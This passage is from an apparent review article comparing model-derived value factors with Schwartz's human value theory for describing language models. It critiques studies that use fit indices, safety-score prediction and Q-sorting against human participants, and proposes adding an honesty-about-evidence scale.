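| Fit to the value scores (CFI, 1 is perfect) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
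| Error of the fit (RMSEA, 0 is perfect) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Picking the safer of two models | 87% ± 9 | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 |
| Harmlessness after training (higher is better) | −1.26 | Not tested | −1.40 |
| Helpfulness after training (higher is better) | 2.16 | Not tested | 2.13 |

The first two rows show how well each scheme explains which values vary together. The five factors do better on one index and slightly worse on the other. All three schemes fit poorly, since statisticians usually look for a CFI of at least 0.90. The comparison also favored the five factors, because Ye and colleagues had built them from half of the same data, while they assigned values to Schwartz's categories by having a language model compare the meanings of the words.

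The safety test used prompts from SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, and measured the values in each model's replies. A simple statistical model then used those values to predict which of two language models had the higher safety score, where guessing would be right half the time. Social Responsibility, Rule-Following and Rationality were associated with higher safety scores, and Risk-Taking and Self-Competence with lower ones.

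This is the main evidence that the new system is more useful, but there are reasons for caution. The four higher-order values did better than the ten basic values, even though they just group the ten more broadly and should contain less information. The most likely explanation is that ten predictors are too many for the 17 models for which Ye and colleagues publish safety scores. The fair comparison is therefore between the new system's five factors and the four higher-order values, where the difference is six percentage points and the ranges overlap widely.

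Saying that the values "predict" safety also somewhat overstates the result, because the values and the safety scores came from responses to the same kind of prompt. A model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock will seem to value rules and also count as safe. A stronger test would measure values in the ordinary advice models give and use them to predict how the models respond to harmful requests.

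In the last test, Ye and colleagues derived a target profile from people's preferences between replies, trained a model towards it, and then rated the model's new replies. The five-factor target gave slightly better results, but they report no margins of error.

They also checked 512 real conversations, chosen from topics likely to involve values, and found that Schwartz's ten basic values covered 93% of them. Their own list covered all of them, with an average of 47.6 relevant values per conversation. If anything, this result supports Schwartz's scheme, though they present it as a weakness. Their method probably counts too many values as relevant, but by the same loose standard, Schwartz's ten values left few conversations uncovered.

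### People and models rank the same statements

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) kept Schwartz's scheme and tested whether models organise its values as people do. They wrote 140 moral statements based on the 19-value version of his theory and used Q-sorting, in which respondents place a fixed number of statements in each column, from most to least important. There were nine columns, and the two end columns held only eight statements each, so respondents couldn't rate everything highly.

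The 35 human participants lived in 22 countries. Twelve models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked all 140 statements, and a program filled the columns from their rankings. Each model ranked them ten times at each of two temperatures, for 240 rankings.

Zheng and colleagues found three shared viewpoints among the people. The largest group, 22 people, put empathy and protection first. Eight people emphasised civic decency, and five emphasised liberty and accountability. Each statement's position in the three viewpoints served as its coordinates on a human map of values. The researchers drew a similar map for each model and compared it with the human one. They rotated the maps to match as closely as possible and correlated the statements' positions. Separately, they correlated the distances between every pair of statements. On both measures, a score of 1 is a perfect match.

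The matches were weak. GPT-5.1 had the best result on the first measure, at 0.372, and DeepSeek-V3 on the second, at 0.176. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to zero on both.

The human map comes from differences between 35 people, while each model's map comes from differences between ten runs of one model, so a mismatch between them doesn't show that models organise values unlike people. If one person sorted the statements ten times, the differences would mostly reflect hesitation and slips, and their map probably wouldn't match the human one either. Five of the 24 combinations of model and temperature have no score because the model gave the same ranking every time, which left no differences to map.

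The published scores suggest that this flaw influenced the results. Models that were less consistent from run to run tended to match the human map better on the first measure. Across the models with scores, the rank correlation between consistency and match, calculated from the paper's scores, was −0.75 at temperature 0 and −0.67 at 0.7. GPT-5.1 was the least consistent model. Treating the 12 models as 12 respondents, as Zheng and colleagues treated the 35 people, would make the comparison fairer and need no new data.

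Zheng and colleagues also report a simpler measure, which compares a model's average ranking with whichever of the three human viewpoints it resembles most. The median correlation was only 0.143, and the highest was 0.332. This measure avoids the problem with the maps, but it is sensitive to wording too. When they paraphrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, the correlation between its new and old average rankings was only 0.099 at temperature 0 and 0.302 at temperature 0.7. A ranking that changes this much with wording can't consistently match any human viewpoint closely. The study therefore shows more about how hard it is to get a stable ranking of 140 statements from a model than about whether Schwartz's categories suit models.

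### What each kind of scheme gives up

Zheng and colleagues chose not to take their categories from models so that researchers could compare people and models directly by having both sort the same statements. There is no human average for Rationality as Ye and colleagues define it, so a high score shows only that one model differs from others.

Researchers could remove this disadvantage by having people answer the same 123 requests for advice and scoring their answers too, since Ye and colleagues' scoring method works on any text. Huang and colleagues extracted users' values from the conversations with Claude, but for privacy reasons they counted only values that users stated explicitly. They therefore found an average of 1.48 values per conversation for users and four for Claude, and the two sets of frequencies aren't comparable.

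A scheme derived from language models can also become outdated as models change. Ye and colleagues' study used 33 models, including GPT-4o, and newer models might produce different factors. Researchers would then have to keep the old scheme or give up comparing scores across years. Schwartz's values don't have this problem because they weren't derived from language models.

The human categories can also be defended without assuming that models resemble people. When someone asks whether to leave a secure job or move closer to an ageing parent, the user's own goals are at stake, and these are the goals Schwartz described, so it is useful to know which of them the model's advice supports. This argument works well for the personal questions in *Value Portrait*, but less well for a request to summarise medical evidence, where the user mostly needs the model to be accurate and to say what is unknown.

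*Do LLMs Have Values?*, which uses Schwartz's theory, acknowledges that instruments designed for people may miss features of models that have no human counterpart. It calls for new methods that examine a model's internal representations directly. Such methods may find new patterns, but researchers would still have to show how those patterns relate to the model's answers.

A more modest solution is to keep the ten values and add a separate scale for honesty about evidence and uncertainty. The earlier search for an eleventh value in people found none, but researchers could repeat it with both people and models, using items such as "admits when the evidence is weak". If the new items correlated with Benevolence or Universalism in people but varied independently across models, they would identify a value that is needed to describe models but missing from the human scheme. Researchers could still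 compare people and models on the original ten.
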